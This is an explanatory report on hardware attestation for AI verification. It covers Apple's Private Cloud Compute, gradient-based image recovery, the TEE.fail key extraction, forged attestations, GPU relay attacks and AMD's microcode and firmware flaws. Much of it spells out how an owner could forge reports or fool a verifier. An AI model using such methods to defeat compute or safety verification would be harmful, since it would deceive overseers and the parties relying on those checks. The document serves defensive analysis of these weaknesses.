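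Husain and Nguyen simulated two such servers that each resized photographs and returned them as JPEGs. The second also computed and kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step would make to a model. Husain and Nguyen entered the measurements of both programs in a simulated log and sent each server the same 27 photographs. Both servers passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical files.

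A server that deletes every photograph can still retain their contents if it keeps the gradients computed from them. A unit in the first layer of a simple model multiplies each pixel value x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. In the gradient, the entry for that pixel's weight is δx and the entry for the bias is δ, which is the same for every pixel, so dividing the first by the second gives x. Husain and Nguyen used about 48 kilobytes of gradient to recover the 64-by-64-pixel image that the model had processed, with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel.

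The experiment provides no evidence about Apple's real servers, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. Its outcome was also guaranteed, because they approved the second program themselves. On the real service, the extra code would be in a published image, where a researcher might find it, but a phone can't inspect the image for it.

Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what servers can store and send out. Apple's design already does some of this, since PCC servers have no general-purpose logging and only predefined records and metrics may leave them.

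### What researchers can examine

Apple publishes the source code of some security-critical parts and an image of every production release, including unencrypted firmware for the Secure Enclave. It also provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use the environment to check the log's consistency, start and modify a release, and send requests to demonstration models. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple pays $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

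One of these rewards went to a researcher who got around the limits on what leaves a server. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from Sentry, the security company where he did the work, traces the flaw to the program that sets up a server as it starts. This program runs with full privileges, but it didn't properly check where it put the files from a downloaded package. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could therefore write files in protected places. In the research environment, the researcher redirected operating data, including data about inference, to his own machine. In Apple's published source code, the function for validating the packages' configuration was empty.

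Apple paid $150,000 and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by improving validation, according to the flaw's entry in a public catalog, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). Attestation did not detect the flaw, because the flawed program was the one Apple meant to run. Publication helped because it gave an outsider the software and a way to run it.

The research environment also has limits. Apple adapted the boot process and kernel to run on a virtual machine, and testing the software on a Mac reveals little about flaws in the server hardware.

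### From source code to running software

Source code is much easier to review than compiled software, but a measurement covers the compiled files. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. A reviewer can then read the source, compile it, and compare the resulting hash with the log. Hashes often fail to match even without tampering, because of small details such as a date or folder name that the compiler inserts into its output.

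Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC has no reproducible builds. Apple has also stripped the published binaries of the symbols that would help readers navigate them. Researchers therefore can't confirm that the running software was built from the published source.

Their experiments turned up several differences between Apple's published account and its service. They altered the tokens on their own devices and watched whether Apple's servers still answered:

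- The published source checks the signature on the eligibility token, but the servers accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.
- Apple's documentation describes a check that a one-time token came from the eligibility token sent with it, but the servers accepted combinations from two different Macs.
- A "one-time" token worked between two and five times.

None of this exposed a user's request, and every request still needed a valid one-time token. But anyone who relied on the source code and documentation would have been wrong about how the servers behaved. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

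Dittmar and colleagues suspect that the running software contains the signature check but has it switched off. If so, even a reproducible build would not have revealed the difference unless the measurement also covered the setting that disables the check.

Apple is not unusual here. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 deployments that use trusted execution environments. Most came from a list of open-source projects for Intel's SGX, and the rest from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces.

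| Stage | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Provided source code and a reference value, or a release to derive one from | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
| Gave the expected measurement | 10 |
| Did so from public documentation alone | 7 |

Much of the drop comes at the first step, where developers hadn't published enough for anyone to try reproducing the build. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one called reproducibility a priority. For the other 105 deployments, a customer can confirm that the hash is the expected one but can't trace it back to reviewed source code.

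A reproducible build can still contain malicious code. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) warns that if every reviewer uses the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same compromised file. Wilde and colleagues describe another approach, in which the software is compiled inside a trusted execution environment that signs the hash of the result. A reviewer then doesn't need to repeat the build, but has to trust the hardware that ran it.

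### What users still take from Apple

Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the server software and operates the log. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, observes in *PCC* (2024), its comment on the design, that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A phone therefore cannot detect a key that Apple certified falsely.

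The software that runs the phone's checks also comes from Apple. Dittmar and colleagues tested iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5 and confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol. Each later update would need its own test.

Users also depend on Apple to find tampering during manufacture. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data center, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets its certificate only after these checks.

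Apple has an independent auditor examine the process. The audit reports come out every quarter, and each covers 12 months. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. The reports therefore support the claim that Apple follows its procedures for preparing servers, but they don't establish what the servers do with a request.

A verifier of AI agreements could use a similar log, but it would be harder to enforce. In PCC, a phone can withhold its request from a server that fails the check. Under an AI agreement, the prover already has the chips, data and model, so a failed check would alert the verifier without stopping the work. PCC's log also lists only the software that servers may run. The servers keep as few records as possible of what they did, which protects users but would leave an inspector with almost nothing to examine.

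### Moving into Google's data centers

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud while continuing to run on Apple's chips, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. They run new Apple models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini, for work such as complex reasoning and tasks that require the model to use other software.

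Google now supplies the building and Intel and NVIDIA supply the main chips, while Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. This arrangement is closer to an AI agreement than the original one was, because Apple has to check machines it neither designed nor houses. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures for checking them.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. If someone extracted an attestation key from a machine outside the fleet, the ledger should help show that the machine doesn't belong. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If both have to agree, a flaw in Intel's hardware alone isn't enough to forge a passing result.

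Apple also doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to keep out a hostile host. It counts the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base, and promises to publish all the binaries. This leaves more software to examine, from more companies. Husain and Nguyen point out that the move adds independent hardware roots but enlarges the set of vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Intel has released the source code of its TDX modules, so outsiders can read some of the added software.

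The protections were incomplete at the time of the announcement. Apple planned to phase them in during the summer preview and to update its security guide later in the year. It also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode so they could test real hardware. The latest audit Apple listed in July covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before the announcement.

Google plans to give its own private AI cloud, Private AI Compute, a server-side memory that works across a user's devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*). A service with a memory has to keep user data, so it can't simply adopt Apple's rule of keeping nothing after each request. Its users would need assurance about who can unlock the stored data and about every later software release that can read it.

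### Attesting a safety test

PCC ties a server to a software release. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety testing by running benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, so that each result is tied to a particular model and test.

For that to work, the signed report has to cover the testing program, a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the questions, and the score. Without the hashes, a developer could test a more cautious model than the one it sells, or choose easier questions. The isolated environment can also hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer, who might otherwise train on them. Both sides need to be sure that the testing program leaks neither, so they would want to read its source and reproduce its build.

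Even with a genuine report, a poor benchmark is uninformative, and a model may score well only because it saw the questions during training. The score applies only to the weights that were inside the environment during the test. To learn whether a public service uses the same model, a customer would need a second attestation, from the machines that run the service, with a matching hash of the weights. Any later fine-tuning changes that hash, so the developer would have to run the test again.

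## TEE.fail: forged attestations from a machine's owner

NVIDIA's joint check, Apple's new servers at Google and the proposal for attested safety tests all depend, at least partly, on a signing key never leaving the CPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such a key with equipment costing under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

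The attack also requires control of the server's operating system. The company that owns the server has both kinds of access, and under an AI agreement that company is the prover.

### What the memory encryption gives away

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which plug into sockets. A CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a protected program's data before sending it to the modules over the memory bus, the wiring that connects them to the CPU. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between a module and its socket, lets an instrument record the bus traffic, but the recording contains the program's data only as ciphertext.

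Intel's server chips encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key stays the same while the program runs, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either 0 or 1 to one address, and the recording shows 9f, 9f, 4c, 9f. An observer can't decrypt these values but can see that the third differs from the rest. If the observer also knows from the source code that the program always starts with a 0, they can work out that the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0.

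This leak is especially damaging when the program is signing something. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, needs a new secret number k for every signature. The number satisfies

s · k = z + r · d (mod n)

where d is the private key, z comes from the hash of the message, r and s make up the signature, and n is a public constant. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows everything in the equation except k and d. If k leaks for even one signature, d follows by simple algebra.

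Signing code typically processes k in pieces and fetches a precomputed value from memory for each piece. An observer who can recognize those values by their ciphertext learns k. *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026), by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that one signing operation was enough to reveal an Intel attestation key.

Signing code can leak secrets through its running time, so programmers write "constant-time" code, which takes equally long whatever the secret is. The researchers extracted keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Constant timing doesn't protect against this attack, which relies on recognizing repeated values rather than measuring time.

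### Keys from fully updated machines

Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Their attack was the first of its kind on DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key that underlies attestation for both TDX and the older SGX enclaves. Intel's verification gave these machines its best status, "UpToDate". A verifier can reject a machine with old firmware, but these machines had no updates left to install.

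AMD's Zen 5 chips have a newer defense called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't protect the wires between the processor and memory, and the researchers extracted OpenSSL signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. This result is narrower than the Intel one because those keys belonged to software the customer might run, while the Intel attack exposed the key that attestations depend on.

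The price of the equipment is probably the most important number in the work. Earlier research had put the cost of watching a memory bus at around $170,000. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded which addresses a protected program used and inferred its behavior from the pattern. Given that cost, projects that relied on trusted execution environments could argue that only well-funded laboratories could carry out physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from secondhand parts and describe it as within a hobbyist's reach.

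The attack takes three minutes by one account and about 15 by another, a difference that hardly matters to an owner with years of access. Schneier (2025) relays the shorter figure in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the longer one.

### How a forged report passes every check

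Intel certifies one Provisioning Certification Key for each server. A small Intel program on the server uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Someone who has extracted the first key can generate a second key on any computer and certify it.

All four of the verifier's checks then succeed. The certificate chain leads to Intel's root key, because Intel certified the stolen key. The signature is valid. The nonce is fresh, because the forger signs whatever number the verifier sends. The measurements match the reference values, because the forger copies them into the report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification software still gave it the UpToDate status.

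An attacker who extracts one server's attestation key can sign for software on any other machine, including one with no protection at all. Any service that sends secrets to attested machines would then send them to the attacker as well. The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX enclaves, without needing to forge an attestation. All of the network's validating machines share one master key. By extracting a different key from one machine's enclave, the researchers could obtain the master key and use it to read the whole network's private data.

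When Intel learns that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key. The researchers had set up a bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine key, and Intel revoked that key in November 2025. To reject the forgeries, verifiers had to download a revocation list updated after 9 November. The researchers distributed a sample verification tool with the bot that contained an older copy of the list, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the forgeries.

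Intel could revoke that key because the researchers had made the forgeries public. A prover that extracted a key from its own server would keep that secret, and its forged reports would look like its genuine ones.

A verifier can make forgery somewhat harder by keeping track of machine identities. Each server's certificate from Intel contains an identifier for that platform. If a prover declares a job on 4,096 GPUs in 512 servers, and all 512 reports carry the same identifier, the verifier can tell that something is wrong. But a prover who owns all 512 servers can extract a key from each. A large AI company could do this, since at 15 minutes per server the extraction would take 128 hours, plus the time to open the cases and install the equipment.

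### A genuine GPU in the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads outside any trusted execution environment. They did this with two applications built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which are used to write and run code, and the other was a front end for a language model.

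The researchers didn't need a key from the GPU, because its report doesn't show which computer it is in. They gave the verifier a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. This is called a relay attack.

In an honest system, the CPU's report closes this gap by showing that the expected software started in the virtual machine. That software collects the GPU's report from the GPU it is using. If the CPU's report is forged, there is no longer evidence that the GPU's report came from the GPU in use. Including the GPU's identity in the CPU's report wouldn't help, because the forger controls what that report contains.

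A prover could exploit this by keeping a few properly configured servers to answer the verifier's requests, while other servers do the real work with no protection or recording software. A verifier who records GPU identities would notice if the same GPU supplied reports for two servers, but not if an otherwise idle GPU supplied genuine reports for a machine the verifier never sees.

A flawed network protocol can also allow relay attacks, without any tampering with memory. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) describes work at TU Dresden that found relay vulnerabilities in several protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted internet connection. Van Lare, whose company sells a competing design, attributes the flaw to how the protocols tie an attestation to a connection, not to the hardware. Software updates can fix that kind of flaw, but the memory encryption in existing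 CPUs can't be changed.

### Three related attacks

TEE.fail was the fourth notable attack on server memory in less than a year.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, made a memory module misreport its size when the server started. As a result, some pairs of addresses that the CPU treated as separate led to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. An attacker can use one address to copy or replace data that the protected program keeps at the other. The BadRAM researchers used this to defeat AMD's attestation.

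In autumn 2025, two teams published attacks within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively recorded the memory bus, and TEE.fail extended the attack to newer machines. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that could create memory aliases while the server was running, so a check at startup would not find them. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

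| Attack | Memory | What it broke | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP, including its attestation | AMD released firmware that checks for aliases at startup |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel: out of scope, though an integrity mode on newer chips can help |
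| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation keys, and software keys under AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no mitigations planned |

BadRAM is the exception in the last column because firmware could detect the misreported memory size, whereas a recorder on the bus changes nothing that firmware could check.

### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors but says such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies had excluded these attacks before TEE.fail. Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it stated the limits of its memory encryption against someone with physical access.

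Schneier, a well-known security writer, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The vendors didn't promise that in their documents. He has a stronger case about how people use the technology, because many projects adopted trusted execution environments precisely to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine.

The exclusion works reasonably well for an ordinary cloud customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a Google data center with armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An attacker would need to bring equipment past all this, install it in a running server and leave with the data. Several people would probably know about the attack, and if one of them talked, the provider could lose far more business than the stolen data was worth. The customer therefore has reason to think the provider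 will guard the hardware well.

Even this customer faces a practical problem, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, made this point in an interview that Wombatech (2025) reproduces. A customer may believe its data is in Google's building when it is in a room someone else controls. It is also unclear whether a government could legally force a cloud company to attack its own customers' enclaves.

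The exclusion leaves out the main adversary in AI verification. The prover employs both the guards at its data center and the technicians who would install the equipment. A company that values its reputation has a reason not to cheat, but verification exists for cases where that reason might not be enough. A state that runs its own data centers can also order its staff to keep quiet.

Inspecting the server afterward gives little protection against this attack, because the owner needs the interposer only while extracting the key. Once the owner removes it, an inspector can open the server and find every part in its proper place, yet the stolen key keeps working until somebody revokes it. So the verifier needs assurance about who had access to the server throughout its life, including before the agreement began.

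CPU attestation still helps a prover guard against remote attackers, but on its own it can't show a rival government that the owner is telling the truth.

### Stronger memory encryption

The direct remedy is to make the same data encrypt differently each time. The CPU can do this by adding a counter that goes up with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The recording from the earlier example might then read 9f, 31, 4c, e8, with no repeated values for the observer to recognize. To stop an attacker from altering the data, the CPU also stores a short authentication tag with each block. The CPU needs freshness protection as well, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old block together with its old counter and tag. A tree of hashes over the counters, with its root inside the CPU, would reveal the substitution.

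All this takes up memory. If each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, for example, the overhead is a quarter of the protected memory, before counting the tree. Protecting 512 megabytes would then take another 128 megabytes, and 1 terabyte another 256 gigabytes. The CPU also has to fetch and check counters, tags and parts of the tree, which slows memory access.

Intel's original SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, had stronger protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. They say combining the old guarantees with the new capacity needs more research.

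Owners of existing servers can't get this protection through an update. Intel told the researchers that changing its microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a CPU, cannot alter the memory encryption engine. Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it as a defense against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. That mode doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because it detects altered data and these attacks only read the bus.

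### Proving where a machine is

The other remedy is to accept that an owner can extract keys and try to show that the machine is somewhere nobody would extract them. Several schemes for doing this are called "proof of cloud", and they differ mainly in who vouches for the location.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the CPU's report with one from the server's TPM. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers. The TPM allows the use of a signing key only if its measurements show that the host is running the approved software. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its TDX report. The verifier checks that the hash matches and that the two reports agree on the software that started.

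This design is meant to defeat a host that runs the virtual machine on its own hardware and relays the TPM's answers from a genuine cloud server. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud and report low overhead. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a verifier accepts only if both reports come from the same physical machine. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary registers for measurements taken after startup.

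The proof assumes that the cloud company doesn't tamper with its own hardware and that nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail violates the second assumption. Someone with a stolen Intel key could rent a genuine cloud server, take the hash of its TPM-protected key and write that hash into a forged TDX report. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the CPU's identifier belongs to the cloud company.

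Google now offers such a check. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, explains that Google runs a public registry of its TDX servers' identifiers, where a verifier can look up the identifier in any TDX report. As with Apple's hardware ledger, a report signed with a key stolen from a machine outside the fleet fails the lookup. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a further check that links a report to a particular virtual machine. The lookup takes little effort, but it covers only Google's servers, and the verifier has to trust Google to keep the registry accurate.

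Intel is working on a version that any hosting company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The profile was still a draft in July 2026. The first release of Intel's tool for creating these statements can extract a machine's identity but cannot yet sign anything, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

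Blockchain projects adopted simpler restrictions while these tools were unfinished. The TEE.fail researchers also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, and showed that a dishonest operator could see users' trades and profit by trading ahead of them. Flashbots, one of BuilderNet's developers, replied that the researchers had used a laboratory copy. The live system accepts operators only in approved clouds and checks their internet addresses against a list. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response either already had such admission rules or added them afterwards, so a valid attestation alone is no longer enough to let a machine join.

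An AI verifier gets little from any scheme in which the owner vouches for the server's location. A Platform Ownership Endorsement from the prover would confirm only that the prover owns the server, which the verifier already knows. The schemes could be useful if the prover rented its computers from a cloud company the verifier trusted, but the largest AI developers often have close financial ties to their cloud providers, and a state might not trust any cloud company in a rival's territory.

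The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that keeps a shared registry of machines, comes closer to what a verifier needs by having human witnesses confirm that a particular provider possesses a particular machine. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, describes a session where participants used prepared scripts, sent random challenges to the machines, checked their TDX reports on the spot and compared hashes of the results. In December 2025 it was still waiting to add a sixth machine. The alliance also plans a level based on the design by Rezabek and colleagues and another with continuous monitoring, but only human witnessing was in operation at the time of the 2026 review.

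Sending witnesses to every machine is slow, because a data center with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. A visit also shows only who had the machine that day, so the owner could extract the key the night before or after.

A factory reset might deal with an attack made before the inspectors arrived. On Intel's platforms, a reset gives the machine a new identity, and endorsements of the old one no longer apply, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Inspectors could watch the reset, record the new identity and refuse any report that used the old one. To guard against later attacks, they would have to seal the server before they left, in an enclosure that shows or prevents any attempt to reach the memory. The flexHEG proposal describes such enclosures for AI chips. No inspectorate has tried combining a reset with a sealed enclosure,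 and every repair that opened a sealed server would require another reset and visit.

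## AMD's microcode flaw: what happens when the firmware cannot be trusted

Sealing a server can keep its owner away from the memory bus, but the owner still controls much of the software that runs on it. In February 2025, Google disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in AMD's processors that let anyone with administrator rights on a server change how the processor carries out instructions, using only software. A virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP could then pass attestation while the processor running it exposed its data.

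### The layers beneath the measured software

An SEV-SNP report includes a measurement of the virtual machine at launch. Several programs run below the virtual machine, and the measurement doesn't cover them.

Microcode is the firmware closest to the circuits. A processor breaks its more complicated instructions into small internal steps, and the microcode defines those steps. The chip maker can patch it after the chip leaves the factory, but the processor loses the patch at every reset, so the boot firmware or the operating system loads it again. The abstract of *EntrySign*, a talk by the researchers who found the flaw, describes microcode as having "maximum control" over the processor's cores.

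AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, is the root of trust for SEV-SNP. Its firmware sets the memory encryption keys, prepares a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and signs the attestation reports.

The BIOS, or boot firmware, starts the server. AMD gives server makers a package containing new microcode and security processor firmware, and each maker builds it into BIOS updates for its own models.

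| Layer | What it does | Who signs updates |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor's ROM | Checks and starts the security processor's firmware | Nobody, because the code is permanent |
| Security processor's firmware | Sets up memory protection and signs reports | AMD |
| Microcode | Defines how the cores carry out instructions | AMD |
| BIOS | Starts and configures the server | The server maker |

A customer can choose and measure the virtual machine, but has to rely on AMD's signature for the microcode and the security processor's firmware.

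### A signature check with an unsuitable hash

Before a processor accepts a microcode patch, it hashes the patch and checks AMD's signature on the result. This works only if nobody can find a different patch with the same hash.

AMD's Zen processors used CMAC for the hash. CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages, but someone who has the key may be able to find two messages with the same code. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes an explanation by Google's engineers, who point out that every Zen processor needs the same key to check AMD's patches. Anyone who extracted the key from one processor could therefore attack all the others that used it. Google considered it safe to assume that such a key would not stay secret forever.

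Google demonstrated the flaw with a deliberately harmless patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The patch also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. According to Google's advisory, its engineers could write arbitrary microcode patches for AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors.

AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025. The list then covered all five generations of EPYC server processors (the 7001, 7002, 7003, 9004 and 9005 series). The first two lack SEV-SNP, but the flaw also undermined the older forms of AMD's memory protection that they use. As of June 2025, AMD had received no reports of anyone using the attack, according to *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice that server maker MiTAC Computing republished.

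EntrySign requires administrator rights outside the virtual machine. A cloud operator has those rights, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect customers from that operator. A malicious patch could break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine without changing its measurement. The security processor would still sign a genuine report with a fresh nonce and a measurement that matched the reference value. That report could be accurate about how the virtual machine started and still give no assurance that its data was safe. TEE.fail, by contrast, required a stolen key to get a false report past the verifier.

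### How the repair becomes visible

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Because a malicious patch that loaded before the fix at startup could interfere with it, AMD also updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a patch.

An operating system update comes too late during startup to fix the flaw. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) tells users that a complete fix needs a BIOS upgrade from their computer's maker. Ubuntu also distributes new SEV firmware, but its *CVE-2024-56161* explains that this package only helps repaired machines attest and doesn't repair the microcode check itself.

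A remote verifier can't see which BIOS a server has installed, so it needs evidence of the fix in the attestation report. SEV-SNP reports include version numbers for several parts of the trusted computing base. For EntrySign, AMD tells users to look for an SNP firmware version of at least 24 on the EPYC 7003 series and at least 23 on the 9004 series (0x18 and 0x17 in hexadecimal).

A dishonest operator might install old firmware and try to make it report a new version number. To guard against this, AMD's security processor derives the attestation key from the firmware version numbers and a secret in the chip. An update that raises a version number therefore gives the chip a new key, which AMD certifies separately.

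A simplified scheme with one version number shows how this can work. Before the firmware starts, the chip takes its secret s and gives firmware version v the value

k(v) = s hashed 255 − v times

Version 24 receives s hashed 231 times, and version 22 receives it hashed 233 times. Version 24 can calculate version 22's value by hashing its own twice more, but version 22 would have to run the hash function backwards to get version 24's, which it can't do. Someone who takes over version 22 can therefore write "24" in a report but can't sign it with version 24's key.

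Suppose a verifier receives reports from EPYC 7003 servers and at first accepts version 20 or later, a figure invented for this example. After EntrySign, it raises the minimum to 24. In May 2026, AMD's bulletin on later EPYC flaws listed a new minimum of 29 for this series and a "mitigation bit" that indicates a particular fix.

| Server | SNP firmware version | Original policy | After EntrySign | After May 2026 |
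|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| B | 24 | accept | accept | refuse |
| C | 29, with mitigation bit | accept | accept | accept |

Server A's report is genuine under all three policies. A refusal means only that the verifier can't rule out an attack on the server, not that one has happened.

The same problem applies to older records. If server B signed a log of training jobs in January 2026, the signature is still valid after May, but the verifier now knows that the server had a flaw when it signed. An inspector reassessing old records will need the full attestation reports, including their version numbers, not just a note that the server "passed".

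### Forged reports without opening the server

Researchers disclosed several more attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. In January, a team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany published StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* says the verifier has to check a different number for this flaw, the microcode version.

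A series of attacks from ETH Zurich went further and forged attestation reports. They exploit the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that connects the cores, the memory and the security processor. Host-controlled software can change some of its routing rules, so the security processor can run exactly the code AMD signed while its reads and writes go to the wrong place.

- Fabricked, disclosed in April, discarded the security processor's writes, so the table of memory ownership was never set up. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5, and AMD also issued updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, according to Tom's Hardware.
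- BreakFAST, disclosed in May, tricked the security processor into changing protected settings for the attacker. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, report that it forged attestations and switched on debugging in a production virtual machine every time they tried, on both Zen 4 and Zen 5.
- Mior, which became widely known in November, let the security processor pass its own startup checks although important memory protections were missing. Its developers report in *Mior* (2026) that a malicious host could then alter a virtual machine's memory or forge valid reports.

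A related attack from the same project, *Staleus* (2026), gave the host read and write access inside a "fully attested" virtual machine.

A sealed enclosure would help against TEE.fail but not against these attacks, which need only software. A prover could carry out BreakFAST on a sealed server with only an operator's normal control. Mior also requires control of the BIOS (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026), but a prover who owns the server would usually have that too.

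Giersfeld and colleagues attribute BreakFAST to two design faults. The security processor used its high privileges even for memory operations that didn't need them, and the host could corrupt the routing rules. They leave open whether Intel's processors have similar weaknesses. Other 2026 research on Intel's TDX used a different method. TDXRay, for instance, recovered users' prompts to a language model by watching how the program used the processor's cache, but it didn't forge attestations.

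Internal and outside audits also find flaws for which nobody has published an attack, such as those in AMD's February 2026 bulletin on its EPYC processors. The index of AMD's *Security is a Priority* lists 19 flaws in that bulletin and 21 in a May bulletin on its graphics products. These counts are a poor measure of the products' security, since a company that looks harder finds more, but they suggest that a verifier should expect to keep raising its minimum versions.

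### What it costs to refuse old machines

A strict verifier would refuse every vulnerable server on the day a flaw becomes public. Honest owners could comply that day only if the fix had already reached them.

| Flaw | AMD's platform firmware for server makers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | December 2024 for Zen 1–4 servers, planned for April 2025 for Zen 5 | 3 February 2025 |
| StackWarp | 30 June 2025 for Zen 5 servers | 15 January 2026 |
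| Fabricked | 26 November 2025 for Zen 5, 15 December for Zen 4 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | 26 November 2025 for Zen 5, 15 December for Zen 4 | 12 May 2026 |
| Mior | Planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

After AMD releases a fix, the server maker has to build and test a BIOS for each model, and the owner has to install it and restart the server. It is also hard to keep a fix secret while so many companies are preparing it. In January 2025, a Google engineer noticed that the computer maker ASUS had listed the EntrySign fix on a public download page, about two weeks before the planned disclosure.

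The list of BIOS versions with the SEV fix for EntrySign in MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* is dated 10 June 2025, 127 days after the disclosure. AMD revised its own bulletin the same day, so some of the updates may have been available earlier. This is one company's date and doesn't show how long owners typically took to install the fix.

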